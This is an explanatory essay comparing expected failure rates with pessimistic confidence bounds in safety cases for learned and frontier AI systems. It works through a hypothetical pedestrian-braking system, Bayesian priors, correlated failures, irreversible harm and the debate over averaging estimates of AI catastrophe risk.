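# Expected versus Pessimistic Failure-Rate Bounds in AI Safety Cases

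## What a safety case claims and the two numbers it can report

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also been interested in safety cases since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, which are company policies on managing severe risks.

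Many of these newer cases concern learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers cannot determine such a system's failure rate by reading its code, so they have to infer it from tests, and they remain unsure of it after any finite number of tests. The safety case can then report either the expected failure rate, which averages over the values the rate might have, or a pessimistic bound, which the rate probably does not exceed. The same test results can put one number under the limit for deployment and the other over it.

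### The top claim

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. Feakins and colleagues object that work on frontier AI focuses on the moment of deployment, whereas safety engineers maintain a case from early development until decommissioning. If they are right, any failure rate in the case needs recomputing as evidence comes in.

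A safety case argues for a top claim, which is often a plain yes-or-no statement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". A reader still has to judge how confident to be that this is true. The paper separates that confidence from any probability inside the claim, using an analogy with weather forecasting. If a forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and past records show that such forecasts come true 19 times in 20, the 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting rather than the weather.

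Other top claims contain a number. One illustrative objective in Buhl and colleagues defines unacceptable risk as a chance of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. For cyber misuse, Barrett and colleagues describe the option of claiming that the probability of harm above a stated size is at most a stated percentage. Such a claim is weaker than saying there is no risk, and the developer may be able to support it with more confidence. Claims like these make explicit the acceptance threshold, which is the largest failure rate at which the decision-maker will allow deployment. They do not specify how to show that an uncertain rate is below the threshold.

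### Demands and the failure rate

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. A neural network detects pedestrians in images, and the system brakes to avoid hitting them. The example in this section is a hypothetical developer who wants approval for a similar system.

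A demand is one occasion on which the system has to act and may fail. Here, a demand is one pedestrian in the car's path, and a failure is not braking when it should. For a chatbot, a demand might be a request, and for a self-driving car, a trip or a mile. In the nuclear example in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997), a demand is a set of circumstances, represented by sensor readings, that requires the reactor to shut down. The failure rate, written θ, is the probability that the system fails on one demand; in older papers, it is called the probability of failure on demand, or pfd. It is fixed but unknown for a given system and environment, and may change if the same car is driven on darker roads.

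Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that probability applies to software because we are uncertain which circumstances cause failure and when they will arise, even though the same program in exactly the same circumstances fails in the same way every time. This aleatory uncertainty remains even for someone who knows θ exactly. At θ = 0.001, about one pedestrian in a thousand meets a car that does not brake, and nobody knows in advance which one. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the value of θ. Bloomfield and colleagues locate it in the assessment rather than in the world, and they thought engineers had long neglected it. More testing can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

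Tests are evidence about θ only if they resemble real use. Suppose 2% of pedestrians appear in heavy rain, the system misses one in ten of those, and it never misses anyone else. Then θ = 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, yet a million tests in dry weather would show no failures. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) addresses this problem for a learned detector of people and vehicles. Because a single pooled failure rate can hide poor performance in particular conditions, it estimates a rate for each situation and weights it by how often the situation occurs. A long run of successes is also weaker evidence than it looks if failures cluster, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. The standard calculation still treats tests as independent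 draws from the demands of real use.

### From test results to two numbers

A Bayesian assessor describes epistemic uncertainty with a probability distribution over θ. The prior is this distribution before the test results, the posterior the distribution after them. A simple and common prior is the uniform one, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If the true rate is θ, the system gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by this probability and rescales the result so that it sums to one. After n failure-free tests the posterior density is

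(n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ.

High values of θ all but vanish from it, because a bad system would very likely have failed somewhere along the way.

The expected failure rate is the mean of this posterior, 1/(n + 2). It is also the probability that the next demand fails, because that probability is the average of θ over all its possible values, each weighted by its plausibility. It therefore combines both kinds of uncertainty in the probability of a single event.

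The pessimistic bound is a percentile of the same posterior. The probability that θ lies below some value b is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 0.95 gives b = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is close to 3/n for large n (the "rule of three"). Reporting a bound also requires choosing a confidence level, which is easily confused with the acceptance threshold. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control policies that software learns by trial and error, uses the confidence level to account for statistical uncertainty and the threshold to set how much risk is tolerable in deployment.

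*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions the expected failure rate and confidence bounds as measures an assessor may want, and warns that what counts as conservative depends on the measure.

### Two meanings of 95% confidence

A Bayesian 95% bound is a value that θ has a 0.95 probability of lying below, given the prior and the tests. A classical 95% bound is the highest failure rate at which a system would still have a 5% chance of passing the test. It uses no prior and assigns no probabilities to θ. For 1,000 failure-free tests, solving (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives b ≈ 0.003.

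When bad systems are common, one of these statements can be true while the other is false. Suppose 100 braking systems each face 1,000 tests. Of these, 90 have θ = 0.003 and the other 10 never fail. Each bad system has slightly less than a 5% chance of a clean run, so the classical guarantee holds. Four or five of the 90 will still pass, along with the 10 good ones, so about three in ten of the systems with a clean record are bad. An assessor who used these proportions as a prior would put the probability that a passing system is bad at 0.31, not 0.05.

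With a uniform prior, the two bounds are almost equal, so the difference is easy to miss. Littlewood and Wright calculate that 99% confidence in a rate below 0.001 requires 4,602 failure-free demands under the Bayesian calculation and 4,603 under the classical one, because the uniform prior in effect counts as one extra failure-free demand.

The choice between the two numbers also depends on whether the assessor is willing to state a prior, because the expected failure rate is a mean over a distribution on θ. Littlewood and Wright point out that classical statistics has no formal theory of prediction equivalent to the Bayesian one. An assessor without a prior can treat a single best estimate of θ as the true value, but after a test with no failures the usual estimate is zero.

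### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose the braking system faces 1,000 representative pedestrians and brakes for every one of them. With a uniform prior, the expected failure rate is 1/1002, or about 0.001, and the Bayesian 95% bound is about 0.003. If the regulator's acceptance threshold is 0.002, the system passes when judged by the expected rate but fails when judged by the bound.

Whether the system passes also depends on the confidence level. The posterior probability that θ is below 0.002 is 86.5%. An assessor who accepts 80% confidence would report a bound of about 0.0016, and the system would pass. The expected failure rate is at roughly the 63rd percentile of this posterior, somewhat above the median.

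More failure-free tests bring both numbers down:

| Failure-free tests | Expected failure rate | Bayesian 95% bound | Result at a threshold of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.029 | fails on both |
| 500 | 0.00199 | 0.0060 | passes on the expected rate only |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | passes on the expected rate only |
| 1,500 | 0.00067 | 0.00199 | passes on both |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.00030 | passes on both |

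The two numbers lead to opposite decisions from 498 failure-free tests up to 1,495. Outside that range, the regulator reaches the same decision with either one. As long as no failure turns up, the bound stays about three times the mean, so a developer needs about three times as many tests to bring the bound under a given threshold. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), 95% confidence in a failure probability of at most one in a billion requires roughly three billion failure-free runs. Under a uniform prior, the expected rate would reach one in a billion after about one billion runs.

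The relative gap between the mean and the 95% bound also narrows once a test campaign has recorded some failures. Ten failures in 10,000 tests give a mean of 0.0011 and a 95% bound of about 0.0017. The choice between them matters most when there have been no failures and few tests relative to the threshold.

When evidence is scarce, the result also depends more on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that priors commonly used as "noninformative" give very different results when no failures have been observed. One of them, the Jeffreys prior, puts extra weight near 0 and 1. For the braking system, it gives a mean of 0.0005 and a 95% bound of 0.0019, so the system now passes on both numbers. A prior based on real background knowledge can change the result much more. In their medical example, 167 patients received a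 new contrast agent and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, whereas a prior based on the known risk of the older agent gives a bound of 0.11% and a mean of 0.022%. Some reliability researchers respond with conservative Bayesian inference. As Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, this method uses only the few beliefs an assessor can defend and computes the worst conclusion compatible with them.

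The pessimistic bound can be lower than the expected failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system never fails, but leaves a 1% chance that a hidden fault makes it fail half the time. The expected failure rate is then 0.005, well over the threshold of 0.002, while the 95% bound is zero.

### Which number to compare with the threshold

It is an open question which of the two numbers a decision-maker should compare with the acceptance threshold, partly because a threshold of 0.002 can mean different things. It may be a limit on the chance that the next pedestrian meets a failure, which is the expected failure rate. Or it may be a limit on θ itself, in which case somebody has to decide how confident they must be that θ is below the limit.

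Under either rule, the decision-maker can approve a system whose true failure rate is above the threshold or reject one whose rate is below it. After the 1,000 clean tests, with the uniform prior, approval has a 13.5% chance of being wrong and rejection an 86.5% chance. The decision also depends on how much harm each mistake does and to whom. Approving a bad system endangers pedestrians, most of whom had no say in the decision. Rejecting a good one makes the developer pay for more tests and lose sales in the meantime. It may also harm pedestrians, if drivers without the system fail to notice them more often than drivers with it would.

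## The argument for judging by the expected failure rate

A decision-maker usually wants to know how likely the system is to fail on the next demand, and the expected failure rate is that probability. This follows from the law of total probability, which adds up the chance of failure at each possible value of θ, weighted by the probability of that value. If f(θ) is the assessor's probability density for θ, the result is

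P(next demand fails) = ∫₀¹ θ f(θ) dθ = E[θ].

The integral is the mean of the distribution, whatever shape f has. If θ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002, the next pedestrian has a 0.001 chance of meeting a failure, the same as with a system known to fail once in a thousand demands.

Bloomfield and colleagues use this equation for a randomly selected demand. They intend f to cover all of an expert's uncertainty, including doubts about the assumptions behind the safety case. They value the equation because it converts confidence in a claim into the probability of an event, which a wider safety case can use directly. To estimate how often a car will fail to brake for pedestrians, an analyst can multiply the number who step into its path each year by the expected failure rate. Bounds are harder to combine, because the product of several components' 95% bounds is generally neither an expected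 rate nor a 95% bound.

### When harm is proportional to the number of failures

Suppose the system will face N demands and every failure does the same harm, h. The expected number of failures is N × E[θ], so the expected harm is N × h × E[θ]. This holds even if failures cluster, because expectations add whether or not the events are independent. The spread of the distribution over θ does not appear in the formula.

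An expected-utility maximiser chooses the option with the best average outcome, weighting each outcome by its probability. With harm of this kind, such a decision-maker needs neither a bound nor a confidence level. If each demand brings a benefit b, deployment does more good than harm on average when E[θ] is less than b/h, which is the acceptance threshold. If one failure does 10,000 times as much harm as one demand does good, the threshold is 0.0001.

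On this view, judging by a bound can increase the harm. Suppose a regulator must choose between two braking systems. System A is known to have θ = 0.0014, while System B is equally likely to have θ = 0 or θ = 0.002. The 95% bound is 0.0014 for A and 0.002 for B, so a regulator who compares bounds chooses A. Over a million pedestrians, however, A is expected to fail 1,400 times and B 1,000 times, so the regulator has accepted 400 more expected failures in return for knowing the rate.

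### When the expected rate is the more cautious number

After clean tests with a uniform prior, the mean looks like the lenient choice, but a small chance of a hidden fault can reverse the order. Suppose θ is 0.00001 with probability 0.99 and 0.1 with probability 0.01. The expected failure rate is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001.

The 95% and 99% bounds are both 0.00001, because θ has a 99% probability of being no higher than that. With a threshold of 0.0001, the system passes on either bound by a factor of ten but fails on the mean by a factor of ten. Over a million demands, the good version would fail about 10 times and the bad version about 100,000 times. The bad version accounts for 99% of the expected failures, but neither bound reflects those failures.

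Testing also affects the mean and the 95% bound differently. A system that fails one time in ten has only a 9% chance of getting through 23 tests without a failure. After 23 clean tests, the probability of the bad version drops from 1% to about 0.09%, and the mean falls just below 0.0001, so the system now passes on both numbers. The 95% bound doesn't change. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend using testing and operating experience to cut off the upper tail of the distribution, where the failure rates are high. But the tests must be able to expose the fault. If the 1% represents a worry that the simulator leaves out some kind of pedestrian, more clean runs in the same simulator won't reduce it.

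The reversal can also happen with a smooth distribution. Reactor safety studies often use a lognormal distribution for uncertain quantities, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal distribution. If ln θ has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

- the median of θ is e^μ,
- the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), and
- the 95th percentile is e^(μ + 1.645σ).

The mean exceeds the 95th percentile when σ²/2 is greater than 1.645σ, or when σ is above 3.29. This is extreme uncertainty. At σ = 3.29, the assessor's central 90% range runs from 1/224 of the median to 224 times the median, a factor of about 50,000. The formula also allows θ to exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, so at this spread it is accurate only for very small medians, such as one in a billion. At lower confidence levels the mean exceeds the bound at a smaller σ, above 2.56 for a 90% bound and 1.68 for an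 80% bound. Below σ = 3.29 the 95% bound is more cautious than the mean, but under a lognormal distribution it is never more than about 3.9 times as large.

Expert judgements seem to fall well below σ = 3.29, at least in the examples that Bloomfield and colleagues give. They plot several lognormal distributions whose most likely rate is 0.003. The mean is 0.004 for a fairly narrow one and 0.01 for the widest. The expected rate therefore depends on uncertainty when the distribution is lopsided, even among assessors who agree on the most likely rate. The widest distribution has a σ of about 0.9, which puts its 95% bound at about 0.029, roughly three times its mean.

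They also asked 12 safety experts to judge the failure rate of a safety function, using a case study from a European nuclear research project. Three of the experts doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The paper reports about 90% confidence that the rate was below 0.01, and a mean of 0.01. An assessor who required 90% confidence would therefore have reported the same figure as one who used the mean. Twelve people judging one system can't establish how often the two figures coincide, but the study shows that this can happen outside artificial examples.

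### How bad the remaining 5% is

A 95% bound marks where the worst 5% of the distribution begins, and it doesn't depend on how high the failure rates are beyond that point. Raising the confidence level helps only if the assessor happens to pick one that is high enough. In the hidden-fault example, the 99% bound is 0.00001 and the 99.5% bound is 0.1, which is 10,000 times higher.

A low mean failure rate guarantees a fairly low 95% bound. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that cannot be negative has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20 times its mean, so a mean of 0.0001 keeps the 95% bound at or below 0.002. A low 95% bound limits the mean much less. With a bound of 0.0001, the mean could still be just over 0.05 if there is a 5% chance that the system always fails.

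Conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance, describes the part of the distribution that the bound leaves out. At the 95% level, it is the average of θ over the worst 5% of the distribution. If q(u) is the value that θ stays below with probability u, then

CVaR = (1/0.05) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0.95 to 1.

In the hidden-fault example, the worst 5% consists of a 1% chance that θ is 0.1 and a 4% chance that it is 0.00001. The average is (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.00001)/0.05, or about 0.02.

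| Distribution of θ | Mean | 95% bound | 95% conditional value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior and 1,000 clean tests | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 |
| Widest lognormal in Bloomfield and colleagues | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.046 |
| Hidden fault: 99% at 0.00001, 1% at 0.1 | 0.0010 | 0.00001 | 0.020 |
| Lognormal with median 10⁻⁹ and σ = 3.29 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

After the clean tests, conditional value at risk is only slightly higher than the bound, but with the hidden fault it is 2,000 times the bound. It is never lower than the mean or the bound, so it suits a decision-maker who wants a deliberately cautious number that still reflects how severe the worst cases are. An expected-utility maximiser does not need it if harm is proportional to the failure rate, because the mean already weights the worst cases by their probability. Conditional value at risk also depends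 entirely on the upper tail, where assessors usually have the least evidence.

### Whether means mislead

When uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, a few extreme values can dominate the mean. Critics object that the mean is then far from nearly every possible rate. In the hidden-fault example, the expected rate is 0.001, but the true rate is either 100 times lower or 100 times higher.

In 2022, Bates made this objection about estimates of the probability that an out-of-control AI system causes a catastrophe. The essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, later won a third prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for challenges to its views on AI. Bates used a model by Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six steps, and asked 42 people for the probability of each step given the ones before it. The survey was small, and its figures matter here only for how Bates averaged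 them. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated the procedure many times. One low answer makes the whole product small, and high answers for other steps cannot offset it because no probability exceeds 1. Most of the products were below 3%, and Bates's headline figure was 1.6%. Bates concluded that "means are misleading" for such problems and that people probably live in a low-risk world.

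The method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). They examined why humans see no sign of other civilisations when multiplying plausible estimates suggests there should be many. When they replaced the single estimates with realistic ranges, they found a substantial probability that the observable universe contains no other intelligent life.

Ted Sanders argued in a comment on Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) that the method does not carry over from civilisations to catastrophes. The expected number of civilisations and the probability that there are none are different quantities, and both can be high. If a galaxy is equally likely to contain a million civilisations or none, the expected number is 500,000, but there is a 50% chance that the galaxy is empty. The probability of a catastrophe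 is already a probability, so dividing it into probabilities of probabilities and averaging them should return the assessor's original number.

Bates got a lower number partly by using a geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p to the odds p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. Zach Stein-Perlman replied in the same discussion that the headline figure should have been the ordinary mean of the simulated probabilities, 9.7%. The braking example supports his reply. The geometric mean of odds for the system with the possible hidden fault is about 0.000011, well under the threshold of 0.0001, even though the faulty version alone contributes 0.001 to the chance that the system fails for the next pedestrian. Using the median would not help either, because a median is a bound at 50% confidence.

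Geometric means are easier to defend as a way of combining different people's forecasts. After re-reading the essay, Sanders accepted that Bates had used them for this purpose. Jaime Sevilla argued that the geometric mean of odds has the best record in forecasting complex events, and that an ordinary mean gives too much influence to whoever states the highest probability. If one expert among ten is alarmed, the ordinary mean is at least a tenth of that expert's figure. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary mean, using the example of two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%, which the essay calls a bad answer, and the ordinary mean gives 5.5%.

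A safety assessor can use the expected failure rate without settling that dispute, which concerns how to merge opinions into one distribution for θ. Once the assessor has that distribution, the law of total probability requires taking its ordinary mean, because exactly one value of θ is true and the assessor does not know which.

Sevilla and Sanders thought that Bates had made a more serious error by treating the steps as independent. Combining one person's answer for the first step with another person's answer for the second removes any tendency for the same people to be pessimistic about every step. A safety case with several layers of protection can contain the same error. Suppose a car fails to brake only if its camera and its backup radar both miss the pedestrian. One expert thinks each sensor misses one pedestrian in 100, another thinks each misses half, and the assessor trusts them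 equally. Taking each expert's view as a whole, and treating the two sensors' misses as independent within it, gives failure rates of 0.0001 and 0.25, with a mean of about 0.125. If the assessor instead averages the experts for each sensor first, each sensor's miss rate is 0.255, and multiplying the two gives an expected failure rate of 0.065, roughly half as high.

Part of Bates's argument holds despite these replies. Bates recommended spending more to find out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and the spread of a distribution matters for that decision. If θ were certainly 0.001, further testing could not change the verdict. With the possible hidden fault, the mean is almost the same, but 23 tests would probably show that the system is safe enough. An expected-utility maximiser who can wait should compare deploying or rejecting the system now with testing it first.

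### The upper tail and the total harm

To use the expected failure rate, an assessor has to defend a full distribution for θ, and the upper tail is usually the hardest part to defend. Suppose the braking assessor is 99% sure that θ is 0.00001 but can only guess its value otherwise. If the guess is one failure in 1,000 demands, the mean is about 0.00002 and the system passes at a threshold of 0.0001. If the guess is one in ten, the mean is about 0.001 and the system is rejected. The verdict changes when the guess reaches about 0.009, and the assessor may have no evidence about whether θ is above or below that figure in the remaining 1% case.

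Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to state a complete distribution, and that some people doubt whether experts have one in mind. An expert may be willing to say only that θ has a 99% probability of being below some value. That statement is already a pessimistic bound, but it does not determine the mean unless the assessor also assumes something about the remaining 1%, such as the worst case.

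The argument also holds only if harm is proportional to the number of failures. The system that may have a hidden fault has the same average failure rate as a system known to fail about once in 1,000 demands, so each has about one expected failure over 1,000 demands. The system with the known rate has a 64% chance of failing at least once. The other has only a 2% chance, but if the fault is present it will fail about 100 times. Salako and Muhammad assess software by the probability that it handles a given number of future demands without failing. For more than one demand, this probability depends on the whole distribution of the failure rate, not just its mean.

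Expected harm is the same for both systems, so judging them by it assumes that 100 failures are exactly 100 times as bad as one. This assumption is reasonable for separate collisions that each injure one person, but harder to accept if thousands of cars run the same software and the failures all happen in the same week, before anyone can recall the cars.

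## The argument for judging by a pessimistic bound

The four main arguments for a pessimistic bound are that copies of a system share one unknown θ, so their failures are correlated; that some harm cannot be undone; that nobody can justify a single prior; and that a developer can choose a prior that makes approval more likely. Each argument has a serious reply, and several replies support using a quantity other than the bound or the mean.

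### Failures that come together

Suppose engineers know that one braking system has θ = 0.001, while another has θ = 0 with probability 0.9 and θ = 0.01 with probability 0.1. Both have an expected failure rate of 0.001, but over 1,000 demands they fail in very different patterns.

| Over 1,000 demands | θ known to be 0.001 | θ either 0 or 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 10% |
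| Chance of five or more failures | 0.4% | 9.7% |
| Expected square of the number of failures | 2 | 11 |
| Expected failures if the operator withdraws the system after the first | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The uncertain system usually never fails, but if it has the fault, it fails about ten times. For someone who doesn't know θ, its failures are not independent. The probability that two particular demands both fail is

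E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of the distribution over θ. This is 0.000001 for the known system and 0.00001 for the uncertain one. A single failure of the uncertain system proves that θ is 0.01, so the chance that the next demand fails jumps from 0.001 to 0.01. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn engineers that epistemic uncertainty may introduce dependence among random events in this way.

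The effect grows with the number of demands. Over 10 demands, the chance of at least one failure is 1.00% for the known system and 0.96% for the uncertain one, so an analyst who ignores the dependence makes almost no error. Over 1,000 demands, the analyst overstates the uncertain system's chance of at least one failure by a factor of six. Beck (2022), in *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*, describes a similar pattern for buildings in earthquakes. Earlier studies found the error negligible when annual collapse rates are small, but it could be significant over a building's lifetime.

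Which system is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If a single failure would end the programme, the known system is worse, because it has a 63% chance of failing at least once. The uncertain system is worse if ten failures do more than ten times the harm of one, as when ten crashes on the same day overwhelm a city's ambulances. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the uncertain system's expected harm is more than five times that of the known system. The 95% bound ranks the uncertain system as worse in both situations, because the bound is 0.01 for that system and 0.001 for the known one.

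If the operator withdraws a system after its first failure, the uncertain system does better than the known one. Its expected number of failures falls to 0.1, and it still serves about 910 of the 1,000 demands on average. The same rule would cut the known system's expected failures only to 0.63, and the operator would have little reason to apply it, because an operator who has accepted a rate of 0.001 learns nothing about θ from a failure. The uncertain system's advantage depends on fast withdrawal. If another 200 demands arrive before the operator can switch the software off, its expected failures rise to 0.3. If all 1,000 demands arrive at once, the operator cannot react and the expected number is one again.

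So a shared θ supports caution mainly when harm grows faster than the number of failures and the operator can't react in time. Even then, a decision-maker can do better than using the bound by estimating the harm from each possible number of failures and averaging those estimates, weighted by probability. The 95% bound is 0.01 whether the probability of the faulty version is 0.06 or 0.6, although the expected harm is ten times as large at 0.6.

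Copies can also fail together on the same demand, even when θ is known. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents, in which one handed its work to the other, over 18,000 missions. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between their failures. Choosing that model from a different vendor made no further significant difference. A safety case that multiplied the two agents' failure rates would therefore greatly overstate the protection added by a second copy of the same model.

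Neither the mean nor a bound on one copy's θ reveals this problem. Engineers face it with ordinary hardware too. According to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), they generally have much information about how often a single component fails but very little about how often several fail together.

A bound also depends on which uncertainties the analyst treats as shared. Suppose one kind of camera never misses a pedestrian and another misses two in 1,000. If half the cars have each kind and every pedestrian meets a random car, θ is exactly 0.001, and so is every bound on it. If all the cars have the same kind and nobody knows which, the mean is still 0.001, but the 95% bound is 0.002.

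Engineers disagree about how much this separation helps. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, consider it crucial because mixing the two kinds of uncertainty can bias the analysis. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns that separating them can lead people to misread the upper and lower limits on a probability. In a review of guidance on earthquake hazards, the US National Academies ask whether users need the separation for their decisions, since the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which models the analysts choose. In the camera example, the separation is useful because it shows whether the failures will cluster.

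### Harm that cannot be undone

Multiplying the failure rate by the number of demands assumes that the system and its surroundings continue as before after each failure, but some failures change them. *A generalized framework for performance-based earthquake engineering* (2026) criticises the standard earthquake model because it treats a structure as returning to its original state after each damaging event, which a collapsed building does not do. The paper replaces that model with one in which a structure moves between states of damage, some of them permanent.

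If a single failure would be terminal, the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one failure over N demands, which is 1 − E[(1 − θ)ᴺ]. For a given mean, uncertainty about θ lowers this chance. The curve (1 − θ)ᴺ is convex, so its average over several values of θ is higher than its value at the average θ. In the braking example, the chance of at least one failure is 10% for the uncertain system and 63% for the other. An assessor who fears a single terminal failure should therefore prefer the uncertain system, even though judging by the 95% bound favors the other one.

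The argument for the bound is stronger when the decision itself is irreversible. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Approving a bad system is then a permanent mistake, whereas a developer can usually overturn the rejection of a good one by submitting more evidence.

A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each demand brings a benefit of 1, each failure does 900 units of harm, and the system will face 1,000 demands. The acceptance threshold is then 1/900, or about 0.0011. The uncertain system passes on its mean of 0.001 and fails on its 95% bound of 0.01. Four policies have the following expected values:

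- Rejecting the system for good is worth 0.
- Deploying it irrevocably is worth 1,000 − 900 = 100.
- Running 300 tests first, at a total cost of 50, and deploying only if they are all clean is worth about 811.
- Deploying it and withdrawing it at the first failure is worth about 910 − 90 = 820.

A regulator who looked only at the mean might approve irrevocable deployment and lose most of the available value. One who used the bound would refuse, which works well if the developer then runs the tests but is the worst of the four policies if the refusal is final. This regulator would also reject the system when the operator can withdraw it immediately, although deployment is then the best choice. The best reply to the argument from irreversibility is therefore that expected utility already includes the effects of irreversibility, provided the decision-maker compares all the available policies,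 not just approval and rejection today.

That reply depends on putting a number on the harm. For the loss of a city, people may disagree about h by a factor of 1,000, and the threshold b/h changes by the same factor. But a pessimistic bound on θ does not remove this difficulty, because someone still has to choose the threshold to compare it with.

### No prior that everyone must accept

Li and colleagues give an example of how much a calculated failure probability can change when data are scarce. A structure's strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and its load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the load exceeds the strength with probability 0.0027. If engineers knew the mean strength only to within 10%, the calculated probability could be anywhere from 0.0006 to 0.010. They might have no good reason to consider any value in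 that range more likely than another.

For such cases, Li and colleagues describe a probability box, which sets upper and lower limits on a distribution and produces an interval for the failure probability, without indicating which values in the interval are more plausible. When there is enough data and the remaining spread is small, they allow an analyst to use the expected value of the posterior. They measure the spread by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the braking system with 1,000 clean tests and a uniform prior, that ratio for θ is about 1, which is not small. It is about 0.3 after ten failures in 10,000 tests, so by this standard the mean is least trustworthy when a system has never failed.

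However, a Bayesian bound needs a prior just as the mean does, so anyone who thinks no single prior is justified has equally good reason to distrust a 95% bound computed from a single prior. The argument supports a classical bound, which uses no prior, or a range of results from many priors.

Using a range of priors still requires judgement about which ones to include. An assessor who excludes none gets an upper limit near 1 for the expected failure rate, however many tests the system passes. For example, a prior that puts all its probability on θ = 0.9 stays the same after any number of passed tests, because Bayes' theorem can't raise the probability of a value that started at zero. The assessor has to rule out such priors, which may be as hard to defend as choosing a single one.

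### Priors that suit the developer

A developer who wants approval has an incentive to choose a favourable prior. Suppose the braking system has passed only 100 tests and the threshold is 0.002. With a uniform prior, the mean failure rate is 0.0098, which is above the threshold. Suppose the developer instead assigns a 50% prior probability to the system never failing and spreads the other 50% uniformly between 0 and 1. The same 100 tests then raise the probability that the system never fails to 99%, and the mean drops to about 0.0001, well below the threshold.

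This is a good argument against letting developers choose priors, but it does little to support Bayesian bounds. In this example, the developer's prior lowers the 95% Bayesian bound from 0.029 to exactly zero, so the bound is even easier to manipulate than the mean. The classical bound stays at about 0.03.

Classical bounds are also vulnerable to selective reporting. If a bad system has a 5% chance of completing a test campaign without a failure, a developer who runs 14 campaigns has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one clean result, and could report only that one. A reviewer can see a declared prior and redo the calculation with a different one, but may never hear about the other 13 campaigns.

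A regulator can deal with both problems by fixing the prior and the number of tests in advance and requiring the developer to report every result. The worry that the developer will choose a favourable prior then no longer counts against judging by the expected failure rate. It remains a strong reason for caution when the developer writes the safety case alone and nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis.

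### Ellsberg's urns and the worst plausible prior

Decision theorists have studied how people choose when they cannot settle on one prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Urn A contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person wins $100 for guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people would rather bet on urn A, whichever colour they have to name.

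No single probability for urn B explains this. Someone who prefers urn A when betting on black seems to think that urn B has less than a 50% chance of yielding black. If they also prefer urn A when betting on red, they seem to think the same of red, but the two chances must add up to 100%. This preference for known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg describes choices of this kind as deliberate and orderly, and says that many reasonable people do not want to follow the standard axioms in such situations. Leonard Savage, who devised those axioms, broke them himself when Ellsberg tested him.

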